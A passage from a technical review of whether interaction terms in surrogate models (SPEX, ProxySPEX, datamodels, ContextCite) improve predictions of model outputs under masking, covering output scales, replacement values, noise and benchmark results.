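Suppose a model's log-odds are −1 plus 2 for each of two parts present, so the parts don't interact on the log-odds scale. The probability is 0.27 with neither part, 0.73 with one and 0.95 with both, so its discrete derivative is 0.95 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.27 = −0.24. The derivative is negative because the second part has little room to raise a probability that is already 0.73, though it looks like redundancy. If the constant were −5 instead of −1, the derivative would be +0.18, which looks like synergy, and if it were −2, the derivative would be zero.

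Kang and colleagues use a third scale for generated text, the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. It suits cases where different passages affect different tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and each of two passages raises the probability of a different token from 0.1 to 0.9. The tokens' log-probabilities add up, so the passages don't interact on this scale, but they do on the other two. The last three columns of the table give the discrete derivative on each scale, using the log-probability of the whole answer.

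| Example | P with neither, one, both | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive log-odds | 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | −0.24 | −0.74 | 0 |
| One passage per token | 0.01, 0.09, 0.81 | +0.64 | 0 | +1.48 |
| Effects that reverse | 0.6, 0.2 or 0.4, 0.9 | +0.90 | +1.91 | +4.39 |

In the last row, each part lowers the probability when alone and raises it when the other is present. "Never" and "fails" interact in this way. An increasing transformation of the output can't change the direction of an effect, so this interaction is positive on every such scale. But if neither part's effect changes direction when the other is present, some increasing transformation removes the interaction. Any claim of synergy or redundancy between such parts should therefore include the scale.

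Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin as the output for their datamodels partly because correctness varies too little. More than 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images were always classified correctly or always incorrectly. They also wanted outputs with normally distributed random error, which suits least squares. They trained 200 networks on one subset and tested whether the outputs for each image were normally distributed. The tests rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, confidence or cross-entropy loss, but not when it was the margin. They call this a heuristic. It concerns the noise between networks trained on the same subset, so it doesn't show that the effects of different photographs add up.

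The margin can also create interactions, because it subtracts the highest wrong logit from the correct one. Suppose the correct logit is 5 and two groups of training images each raise a different wrong logit from 1 to 3. The margin is 4 without either group and 2 with one or both, so the pair has a derivative of +2 even though every logit is additive.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate to identify which sentences of a context led a language model to its response. The surrogate predicts the response's log-odds instead of its probability, because linear predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes the same choice for individual tokens. In one *ContextCite* example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect,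 and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

Log-odds exaggerate differences near 0 and 1. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 counts as much as one from 0.09 to 0.91. A least-squares fit to log-odds may therefore include terms for changes that no user would notice.

### What replaces a removed part

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how a poor replacement value distorts interactions. Their example is the function

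w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

for the input x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, where the output is w. Replacing x₁ with 2 or x₂ with 3 switches the product off, so with these replacements the function is a single AND term with weight w. If both replacements are 1 instead, the Möbius coefficients are 2w for the constant, −4w and −3w for the single inputs, and 6w for the pair. The pair's weight is w times the two changes in the inputs, 2 and 3, so a replacement further from the original value gives a larger interaction.

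More generally, an AND of this form can split into up to 2ʳ terms when r of its inputs have the wrong replacement, and the extra terms are all of lower order. In images, however, the replacement can also create new patterns, such as a line formed by several black patches.

Ren and colleagues compared replacement values for masked inputs on two image sets, measuring how much of the original interaction effects remained after masking and how much new effect masking introduced. Lower scores are better. Zeros scored 1.17 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Average values scored 0.30 and 0.80, and blurring scored 0.42 and 0.73. The order changes with the data, so no simple replacement is safe by default. Learned replacement values scored best, at 0.22 and 0.12, partly because Ren and colleagues define the best replacement as the one that gives the simplest set of AND terms.

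The main choice in masking text is whether to replace it with a placeholder or delete it. Kang and colleagues insert a mask token, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence and note that a placeholder would also have been possible. Deletion leaves no strange token, but it moves the remaining words together and can produce a new sentence. Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a fluent negative review, while deleting "fails" leaves a broken sentence. The two results differ in grammar as well as meaning, and a pair score would include both differences.

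Masking an attention head usually means replacing its output with zero or with its average. Suppose that a later unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and that both heads output values close to 1 on every natural input. On those inputs, the unit adds the two values and subtracts 1. If h₁ is 1.2 and h₂ is 1.1, the unit outputs 1.3. Zeroing one head reduces this to 0.1 or 0.2, and zeroing both gives 0, so the derivative is 1.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1. If we instead replace the outputs with their average of 1, the unit outputs 1.2 or 1.1 with one head replaced and 1.0 with both, so the derivative is zero. The interaction measured by zeroing is a property of the network, but it doesn't occur on natural inputs.

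Realistic replacements can create interactions too. Suppose that two features are always equal, both +1 or both −1 with equal probability, and that a model outputs the first and ignores the second. For an input where both are +1, a method that fills in a missing feature from the one that remains gets an output of 1 when either or both features are kept, and 0 on average when neither is. The derivative is −1, which indicates that the features are completely redundant, even though the model never uses the second. If the method instead draws the missing value independently of the other feature, the derivative is zero, but some of its inputs combine +1 with −1, which never happens in the data.

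### Inputs that training did not cover

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant patches of a brain scan in which an image classifier had correctly found a tumor. The classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Across many scans, masking moved predictions towards "healthy", and the strength of this bias depended on how much of the image was masked.

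Such a bias can create interactions between unrelated parts. Single scores can account for the shift if every removed part changes the logit by the same amount, but not if the shift grows faster than the number of removed parts. For example, a shift of −c times the square of that number gives every pair a score of −2c. With 100 parts, that is 4,950 equal and possibly small interactions, a pattern that neither SPEX nor boosted trees can recover well.

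Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without retraining the model, by applying a linear transformation to its logits. They fit the transformation so that the prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias and often did as well as methods that need more computation, such as retraining. On the brain scans, it also improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP gave to single features. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial.

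That conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for interaction terms. Interaction scores are linear in the output, so a single linear transformation of the logits only mixes each pair's scores across classes. It generally can't cancel a shift that varies nonlinearly with the number of removed parts. Sridhar and colleagues also fit a separate transformation for each fraction of masked features, which worked better and could in principle remove such a shift.

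Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the stricter position that a removal is valid only if the model has been trained on inputs with such removals or explicitly regularized for them. Otherwise, they argue, the output reflects how the model extrapolates and may reveal little about the role of the missing part. Their model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for masked words because it was trained to restore words after a varying share of them was hidden. They work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, and the argument favors the company's product.

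The requirement is reasonable for claims about how a model uses an intact input, but meeting it doesn't rule out misleading interactions. A model trained to restore missing words will presumably infer them from the rest of the text. Words that predict one another may then appear redundant, as the two equal features did. Ren and colleagues also caution that replacements may make an input look unnatural to a person without creating abnormal features inside the network.

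Datamodels largely avoid the problem, because each network is trained on the subset it represents. But small subsets still produce weaker networks. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93 per cent with all the photographs to 90 per cent with half and 72 per cent with a tenth. Interactions measured on the smallest subsets therefore describe much less accurate classifiers than the one trained on all the photographs.

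### When the masked system is the one to predict

Effects of the masking are not errors if someone intends to use the masked system. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use their scores to select the most relevant sentences, then have the model answer again from only those sentences. This shortened context is the real input, so a surrogate should predict the model's response to it, even if the text is unusual.

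The same is true of heads that an engineer plans to remove permanently. In the example with two heads, zeroing either one nearly eliminates the unit's output. The engineer needs to know this, and replacing the heads with their averages would hide it. Likewise, someone predicting how often a model will answer correctly needs the probability scale, where the −0.24 in the first example is real.

This defense holds only if the masks remove things the same way the application does. A surrogate fitted to inputs masked with placeholders is weak evidence about the effect of deletion. The defense also doesn't justify claims about the intact model, such as that it treats two passages as interchangeable.

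### Noise

Random error has no such defense, because no surrogate can predict it. When v(S) comes from a newly trained network, the highest R² that any surrogate can reach on new masks is

V / (V + σ²/T)

where V is the variance of the average output across masks, σ² is the variance between seeds on the same mask, and T is the number of networks averaged for each test mask. If V and σ² are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one network per mask, 0.95 with 20 and 0.99 with 100. A linear R² of 0.50 could therefore mean that interactions account for half of the variance, or that there are none and the rest is seed noise.

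Ilyas and colleagues estimated this limit by measuring the error that would remain if a predictor knew the average output for every subset exactly. They also averaged 100 networks per subset when comparing predictions with true outputs. For fitting, training one network on each of many subsets is usually better, because each new subset helps average out seed noise and also adds information about another combination.

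With 100 parts and 10,000 masks, adding all the pairs improves predictions only if they explain more than about half of the variance that the linear surrogate misses. Noise makes that harder. If two thirds of the missed variance is seed noise, pairs can explain at most the remaining third, so adding all of them makes predictions worse even if every real effect that the linear surrogate misses is pairwise.

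A fixed network gives nearly the same output every time it runs under the same mask, but its score may still be imprecise. Butler and colleagues computed their score from 120 questions. At 50 per cent accuracy, such a score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions. A small interaction between heads may therefore be specific to the questions chosen.

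Noise affects Möbius and Fourier coefficients very differently. A Möbius coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error is 2^(k/2) σ. A Fourier coefficient computed from all masks averages 2ⁿ outputs, and its error is σ/2^(n/2) at every order. With ten parts and a σ of 0.1, the errors are:

| Order | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
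|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.003 |

This amplification is part of why Kang and colleagues chose parity terms. In a list of raw Möbius coefficients, fifth-order terms with weights around 0.5 could easily be noise.

However, Fourier coefficients make only lower-order interactions easier to detect, because they still use every output at those orders while Möbius coefficients use only a few. An AND of all ten parts is no easier to detect, since its Möbius coefficient of 1 and its Fourier coefficient of 1/1024 are each about a third of their error. A full unpenalised fit makes the same predictions in either notation, so the noise amplification matters mainly when someone ranks individual Möbius coefficients or discards the small ones.

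### Checks

Changing the output scale is the easiest check because it needs no new model runs. One can fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds, convert its predictions back to probabilities, and compare its R² with that of a second-order surrogate fitted directly to the probabilities. The conversion is necessary because R² values computed on different scales are not comparable. If the linear surrogate does equally well, the thousands of pair terms are unnecessary on the log-odds scale.

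Rank correlation can also help show whether an interaction comes from the output scale, because it doesn't change when the output goes through an increasing transformation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it to compare the predicted and actual effects of random removals. In the first example of this section, the linear surrogate fitted to probabilities has an R² of 0.94 but ranks all the masks correctly, so its error comes only from the output scale.

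To test whether an interaction depends on what replaces the masked parts, one can measure it with deletion, a placeholder and neutral text, or, for attention heads, with outputs set to zero and to their average. For one pair of parts, 50 random contexts with four masks each take 200 runs per replacement. An interaction that changes sign between replacements can't support a claim about the intact input. One can also include parts that should be irrelevant, such as sentences on another subject. If these all interact with one another by a similar amount, the cause is probably the number of parts removed.

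Repeating the measurement shows how much of an interaction is noise. Training several networks on the same subset of the training data reveals the variance between seeds. If the model is fixed, fitting the surrogate to two separate sets of masks shows which interactions appear in both.

Tests on unseen random masks also catch terms fitted to noise, but they can't reveal an artifact of the replacement, because the test masks use the same replacement and the surrogate predicts the artifact equally well on them. The surrogate therefore also needs a test on the removals people care about, carried out as they would be in practice.

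Ilyas and colleagues tested their linear datamodels on new random subsets, then on removals of between 10 and 1,280 selected photographs from the full training set. They compared the margins after each removal with an average over 10,000 networks trained on all the photographs. They retrained up to 20 times for each removal, and the predicted and measured effects matched visibly more closely with 20 networks than with one. If a second-order surrogate predicts better than a linear one on random masks but not on removals like these, its pair terms may describe the replacement used in masking, or contexts that the real removals never produce.

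## Do interaction terms improve predictions for masked inputs and removed model components?

Interaction terms improve predictions for masked inputs. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets, and at every input length it predicted the outputs for random masks better than a linear surrogate did. The gain is generally largest for short inputs, and achieving it takes thousands of model runs. A pruning experiment by Butler and colleagues suggests that interaction terms also improve predictions for removed components, but they scored the pruned models on only 111 questions.

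### Predicting outputs for random masks

The Sentiment dataset has 160 movie reviews. The parts are words, and the output is DistilBERT's logit for the positive class. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the parts are sentences. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph, and the parts are words. Kang and colleagues took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer them. The output for a mask is how likely the model is to repeat its original answer.

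They grouped the inputs by length and fitted each surrogate to about 16,000 to 43,000 masks per input, with more masks for longer inputs. They then computed R² on 10,000 random masks per input. In the table, the linear fit and the fits of order two to four are regressions on random masks with a keep rate of one half. The last column is calculated from the linear and SPEX columns.

| Data | Parts | Linear | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | SPEX | Share of the linear residual that SPEX explains |
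|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 | 88% |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 | 78% |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | | | | 0.87 | 62% |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | | | | 0.82 | 51% |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | | | | 0.76 | 37% |
| | 512–1,013 | 0.61 | | | | 0.73 | 31% |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | | | | 0.71 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 79% |
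| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | | 0.67 | 35% |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 | 22% |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | | | | 0.63 | 21% |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 | 41% |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | | | | 0.51 | 30% |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | | | | 0.67 | 42% |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | | | | 0.48 | 7% |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | | | | 0.55 | 13% |

For the shortest inputs, the regressions have many more masks than terms, so the rise in R² from adding each order is roughly that order's Fourier energy, or its share of the variance. In the short reviews, single words account for 84 per cent of the variance, pairs for 12, triples for 3 and sets of four for 1. In the short HotpotQA inputs, the corresponding figures are 38, 25, 14 and 7 per cent. Interactions, including the larger ones, therefore account for much more of the variance in HotpotQA, where a question needs several facts.

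However, the R² of 1.00 on the shortest reviews is not a held-out result, because most of the test masks must also have been in the training data. An input with 14 parts has only 16,384 possible masks, and the surrogates for inputs of this size were fitted to 21,504 masks. The overlap is negligible for inputs with about 20 or more parts.

SPEX does not always beat an ordinary regression with explicit interaction terms. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, the third-order regression reached 0.72 and SPEX 0.67. Kang and colleagues report no second-order fits for 64 or more parts because they judged that these would take too much computation, but at moderate lengths there would have been enough data. An input with 100 words has 5,051 terms up to order two, and SPEX used 31,488 masks at that length. By the rule for adding a block of terms, the pairs would have to explain only 16 per cent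 of the linear residual to improve the fit. If they explained about two thirds of it, as they did in reviews of 32 to 63 words, a second-order regression would reach about 0.87, the same as SPEX. At 250 words, the regression is no longer competitive because there are 31,125 pairs, almost as many as the masks.

SPEX explained less of the linear residual for longer reviews. Its surrogates also had fewer terms, averaging 370 for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. Even so, the surrogates for the longest reviews predicted the output better than a linear surrogate with more than a thousand terms. The R² values are compatible with at least two explanations for the decline in explained residual: the model's output may depend on many weak interactions in a long text, or SPEX may miss interactions because it always sorts them into 256 bins.

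DistilBERT normally reads at most 512 tokens, so unless Kang and colleagues split the reviews in the two longest groups, many of the masked words in those reviews never reached the model. A surrogate would then be correct to ignore those words, but the results for these groups would provide little evidence about interactions among a thousand words that all affect the model's output.

Even with interaction terms, the surrogate models left a third to a half of the variance in DROP unexplained. A paragraph missing half its words is often unreadable, so the probability of repeating a particular answer may depend on details that no short list of terms can capture.

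The choice of index can matter more than the order. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, second-order Faith-Shap scores, which depend mainly on nearly full and nearly empty masks, had an R² of −19.14 on half-masked text. KernelSHAP, which has no interaction terms, had an R² of −1.09 on the same inputs, and fourth-order Faith-Shap reached 0.73. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, third-order Shapley-Taylor scores had an R² of −710.85, partly because Kang and colleagues had to estimate thousands of scores by sampling, and the errors add up in the prediction. Interaction terms improve predictions at a given keep rate when the fit targets masks at that rate.

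### Results with fewer masks

Butler and colleagues tested whether the advantage survives on smaller budgets. They compared ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to random masks, with SPEX and with a linear surrogate fitted with an L1 penalty. They used 20 movie reviews, 50 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. (For HotpotQA and DROP, the main text names two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix names a single one with 3 billion.)

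For the photographs, the parts are 48 image patches and the words of the caption. The model is CLIP, and the output is its contrastive loss, which measures how well it distinguishes the correct caption from the other photographs' captions.

The budget was 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n masks. The table gives the smallest and largest budgets for a typical input of each dataset, next to the number of masks that Kang and colleagues used for SPEX on inputs of that length.

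| Data | Typical number of parts | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Full SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DROP | 384 words | 6,593 | 26,373 | 35,328 |
| HotpotQA | 96 sentences | 1,264 | 5,057 | 31,488 |
| MS-COCO | 72 patches and words | 888 | 3,554 | 27,648 |

ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on 1,000 test masks per input about 15 to 25 per cent better than the linear surrogate, on average across the datasets. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The gap between ProxySPEX and the linear surrogate widened with more model runs, because the linear fit stopped improving.

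This plateau occurs because a linear surrogate for 384 words has only 385 coefficients, which a few thousand masks are enough to estimate well. On reviews of this length, the linear R² was 0.62 with 35,328 masks, and the approximate error formula for least squares gives about 0.60 with only 6,593. Almost all of the remaining error comes from interactions, which a linear surrogate can't represent however many masks it is fitted to.

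In these tests, SPEX came close to the linear surrogate only at the largest budgets. Kang and colleagues, however, report that SPEX often still predicted better than linear and second-order fits when they cut it to a sixteenth of its usual number of masks, or about 2,000 for 100 parts.

The baselines may explain part of this disagreement. The two linear methods Kang and colleagues used were LIME, which has an L1 penalty but concentrates on masks near the full input, and ridge regression on uniform masks, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. The linear surrogate in the later comparison combines an L1 penalty with uniform masks, so it should be a stronger baseline when masks are scarce and few parts matter.

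### When a linear surrogate is the better buy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite in 2024 on the assumption that a response usually depends on only a few sentences of the context. When it does, a sparse linear surrogate can be fitted with very few masks.

A linear surrogate fitted with an L1 penalty can work with few masks. With 98 sentences, three of them relevant, and 200 masks, the approximate formula for the L1 penalty implies that estimation error adds about 15 per cent to the variance that the best linear surrogate leaves unexplained. On HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, this would lower the linear R² from 0.53 to about 0.46. SPEX reached 0.63 on these inputs, with around 150 times as many masks. Whether the extra 0.17 of R² is worth the additional masks depends on the price of a model run, and someone who only wants to know which sentence an answer came from may not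 need it.

The HotpotQA results probably understate how well linear surrogates work in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to require combining facts. The comparison is also inexact because ContextCite predicts log-odds, while the HotpotQA figures are for log-probabilities.

Fumagalli and colleagues write that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with fewer than 5 masks per part but only comparable with larger budgets, which seems to weaken the case for interactions further. For 100 parts, the threshold would be 500 masks. The ProxySPEX experiments all used larger budgets than that, so the remark would contradict all of their results if it were about predicting outputs.

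But the remark is about estimating Shapley values. KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of masks grows, whatever interactions the model has, so any advantage from modeling the interactions must fade with more data. The advantage in predicting outputs need not fade, because a linear surrogate misses all the interaction energy even when its coefficients are estimated perfectly. A user who wants only a Shapley value for each part can therefore ignore ProxySPEX at moderate budgets, but this doesn't follow for a user who wants to predict outputs.

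### Removing the parts that matter most

R² on half-masked inputs says little about small deletions. Both groups therefore ran a removal test, which starts from the full input. The surrogate chooses the r parts whose removal it expects to change the output most, and the model then runs without them. The score is

|v(all parts) − v(all but the chosen r)| / |v(all parts)|

A higher score means that the surrogate found parts with a larger real effect.

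Interaction terms can improve this choice even when the single scores are accurate. Suppose that three sentences each contain the answer to a question, and the output drops by 1 only if all three are removed. Two other sentences each add 0.3 to the output, independently. At a keep rate of one half, the best linear surrogate gives each of the three copies a score of 0.25. The three sentences with the highest scores are then the two worth 0.3 and one of the copies. Removing them lowers the output by only 0.6, since two copies are left. A second-order surrogate predicts a drop of 0.35 for removing those three sentences and 0.75 for removing all three copies. Choosing the set with the largest predicted drop therefore selects the copies, and removing them lowers the output by 1.

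Kang and colleagues found that SPEX did about as well as the second-order methods on short Sentiment reviews. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 parts, it chose more influential parts than every other method. On longer inputs, where they ran no other interaction methods, SPEX beat all the linear methods.

With the largest budget, 8n log₂ n masks, the parts that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by the linear surrogate. SPEX beat the linear surrogate only on Sentiment, mostly because of differences in budget. The Sentiment inputs received about three quarters of the masks that SPEX normally uses, while HotpotQA and MS-COCO received less than a fifth. DROP received as many masks as Sentiment, but even with its full budget, SPEX's R² was only 0.04 higher than that of a linear fit on paragraphs of that length.

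Like the test on pruned attention heads, the removal test checks only the mask that the surrogate rates highest. Its score also divides by the original output, so inputs with outputs near zero can dominate the average. A drop of 2 in the logit counts as 0.5 if the logit was 4, but as 20 if it was 0.1.

In the SPEX paper, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered an altered trolley problem correctly in only 11.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. The correct answer is not to pull the lever, and the problem's last sentence supports it by warning that pulling may cause physical strain. SPEX nonetheless gave many words in that sentence negative scores and identified a notable interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. SHAP gave the most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them.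 The deletion confirms that the sentence hurt the model's answers, but it doesn't show that interaction terms were necessary to detect this. Many of the words had negative scores individually, so a linear regression on the same masks might also have identified the sentence as harmful.

### Finding the sentences that people marked

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used these annotations to check whether the strongest interactions consist of relevant sentences. For each of the ten strongest interactions, they computed the share of its sentences that annotators had marked, and then averaged the shares. They compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, both at third order because no question needs more than three sentences.

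SPEX had the highest recovery rate for every number of training masks. It came close to its best result with few masks, while the other methods needed many more. In an example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This is very unlikely to be luck, since 128 sentences form 341,376 possible triples, but it is a single selected example.

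The highest possible recovery rate depends on how many sentences people marked. If they marked two, only three sets contain nothing but marked sentences: each sentence alone and the pair. The other seven interactions on the list must include an unmarked sentence, which limits the rate to 0.77. With three marked sentences, the limit is 0.90. A linear surrogate can list only single sentences, so its rate could not exceed 0.2 with two marked sentences or 0.3 with three. The recovery rate therefore cannot show whether interaction terms find the relevant sentences better than linear scores do, and Kang and colleagues use it only to compare interaction methods with one another.

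Matching human annotations is also a different goal from predicting the model's output. The annotations mark what a reader needs for the correct answer. A model may have learned the answer in training or take it from an unmarked sentence, and a surrogate that described this accurately would score lower.

### Exact matching over all masks

A research program on AND and OR interactions makes a stronger claim than any R² result above. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* relies on a theorem that a sum of interaction terms exactly matches a model's output on all 2ⁿ masks, and treats this match as a theoretical guarantee that the interactions can count as the model's detailed inference patterns.

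The theorem is correct, but it would also hold for a list of random numbers, since 2ⁿ weights can reproduce any 2ⁿ outputs. The match is therefore not evidence of prediction or of how the model works internally. The number of terms needed for a close match, however, does depend on the model.

The study's main experiment tested whether the weights stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. It covered 50 open language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC and MMLU. The experiment masked words in the question and answer options. The rest of the prompt came from five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

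The weights changed a great deal. Among the large terms, when a change of template also changed the model's answer,

- about half reversed their sign,
- 43 to 47 per cent kept their sign but more than doubled or more than halved,
- 3 to 7 per cent stayed about the same.

When the answer stayed the same, the weights were more stable, but most of the large terms still fell into the first two groups.

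The study summarizes this with a score for each model. For every large term, it divides the change in weight by the average size of the two weights, then averages the results over terms, questions and pairs of templates. A term that reverses its sign always contributes 2, the maximum, however small its weights are. The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Scores were lower for larger models, for models fine-tuned on instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parameters, had higher scores than ordinary models.

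High-order terms were the least stable, which the study interprets as a sign that language models represent complex patterns unreliably. Part of the instability probably comes from how the weights are calculated, because Möbius coefficients amplify noise more at higher orders. If a new template shifts every output slightly and independently, a pair's weight changes by about 2 times the typical shift, and a nine-word term's weight by about 23 times. High-order weights would therefore be less stable even in a model that represented complex patterns reliably. The instability may also be partly due to the output being freely divisible between AND and OR terms.

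A surrogate's predictions can stay stable even when its weights change a lot, because changes in several weights can cancel when added up. A surrogate fitted under one template might therefore still predict the outputs under another. A held-out test on masks from the other template would settle the question. Until then, anyone reusing a surrogate on slightly different prompts has a reason to keep to low-order terms, whose weights changed least.

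### Removing attention heads

The first surrogates for model components were also linear. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) introduced COAR, which fits a linear surrogate to a network's outputs after random sets of its components have been disabled. COAR fits one score per component, which keeps the regression manageable when there are many components. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs. At 1.7 seconds per mask, collecting one mask per pair would take about ten days.

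To keep the problem small, Butler and colleagues masked heads in only three layers at a time (the first, middle or last three), a total of 96 heads. For each group of layers, they fitted ProxySPEX and a linear surrogate with an L1 penalty to the same 5,000 masks. They then used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. As a third method, they drew 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size and chose the set with the highest accuracy on the 120 history questions used for fitting.

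The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on the 111 test questions than either alternative, in all three groups of layers and at every level of pruning. The advantage over random search is more surprising, because random search used 5,000 new model runs for each level of pruning and tried only sets of the right size, whereas the surrogates reused one sample in which nearly all sets kept between 33 and 63 heads. However, choosing the best of 5,000 sets by their results on 120 questions favors sets that did well on those questions by chance. This affects a surrogate less because it combines the results of many sets.

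The small test set limits what a single comparison can show, because each question accounts for 0.9 percentage points. If two pruned models disagree on 20 questions, and one is right on 13 and the other on 7, the first leads by more than 5 points, but that split is well within chance. The evidence is the agreement across the nine combinations of layers and pruning levels, which is weaker than nine separate experiments would be because all nine used the same questions.

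The share of interaction energy grows with depth, especially for interactions within a layer, so a linear surrogate should miss more in later layers. But the masking itself contributes to interactions within a layer. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues multiply the output of the remaining ones by 32 divided by the number kept in that layer. With 16 heads kept, the factor is 2. Restoring one more head lowers it to 1.88, which shrinks the contributions of the other 16 by 6 per cent. Each head's effect therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present, even if the network simply adds their outputs.

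The same rescaling applies in every layer, so it can explain the growth with depth only if later layers are more sensitive to it. They may be, since the last layers have few or no layers after them to compensate for a distorted signal. Repeating the experiment without the rescaling, or with each removed head replaced by its average output, would show how much of the growth comes from the network itself rather than from the rescaling.

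## Do interaction terms improve predictions about changes to the training data?

Interaction terms improve predictions when the model has to combine facts from several groups of training data, or when several groups supply the same fact. On a task built this way, pair terms roughly doubled the R² of a linear surrogate. They did not improve predictions in a fine-tuning test with 88 trained models. Linear datamodels already predict well for individual photographs.

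### Grouping the examples

Each mask takes more computation here than in any other setting, because it requires training a new model. Training a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 takes 17 seconds on one A100 graphics card. Ilyas and colleagues trained 3.15 million of these classifiers across four subset sizes. They trained 300,000 of them on half of the photographs, which is six classifiers per photograph but only one for every 4,000 pairs of photographs.

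An L1 penalty makes it possible to find strong pairs with fewer networks than pairs. With 300,000 networks and 1.25 billion irrelevant pairs, the pair that fits best by chance would seem to explain about 0.014 per cent of the residual variance. Two near-duplicates might have a larger effect than that, but thousands of weaker pairs would go undetected, however large their combined effect. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues applied to these networks, avoids listing the pairs but is affected by the same noise.

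The usual solution is to mask whole groups of examples. A second-order surrogate has 56 terms for 10 groups, 301 for 24 groups, and 1,276 for 50 groups. With four networks trained per term, fitting a second-order datamodel over 50 groups of CIFAR-10 photographs would take about a day on one graphics card.

The choice of groups determines which interactions the surrogate can represent. If two photographs in the same group interact, their interaction is included in that group's single score. The pair score for two groups of 1,000 photographs each combines the interactions of a million pairs, so a few strong interactions can be obscured by the rest. Random grouping makes this worse because it scatters related photographs, while grouping by source or topic keeps them together.

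### What linear datamodels already predict

Ilyas and colleagues chose a linear surrogate for simplicity, though they acknowledge that a more complex one might seem the natural choice for something as complicated as training a neural network. They justify the linear surrogate mainly by its accuracy. On new random subsets, its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the expected margin. If that holds for each test image separately, interactions explain at most 2 per cent of the variance. If the figure pools several test images, differences between easy and hard images account for part of the correlation, and interactions could matter more.

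For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training photographs chosen using the datamodels (0.4 per cent of the training set) was enough to make the networks misclassify the image. When the chosen photographs were mislabelled instead of removed, 35 were enough.

Linear surrogates have an advantage when the parts are small and numerous. Suppose the output is the logarithm of the share of the data that a mask keeps, so that each additional example helps a little less. With 50,000 parts and a keep rate of one half, that share rarely differs from 50 per cent by more than half a percentage point, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. The pairwise terms together have about 0.001 per cent as much variance as the single-part terms. With 24 groups, the kept share varies far more, but the figure is still only about 2 per cent. Gradually diminishing returns therefore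 don't justify interaction terms, even for grouped data. Strong interactions require a more abrupt change in the output, such as when the model either learns a fact or doesn't.

### Kernel surrogates

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, replace the list of terms with a measure of similarity between masks. Their surrogate predicts the output for a new mask from its similarity to the masks already tried:

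g(m) = Σ θₛ exp(−γ · number of groups on which m and mask s differ)

The sum runs over all the masks that were tried. Kernel ridge regression finds the weights θₛ, with a penalty to prevent overfitting. The constant γ determines how quickly the similarity falls as two masks differ on more groups.

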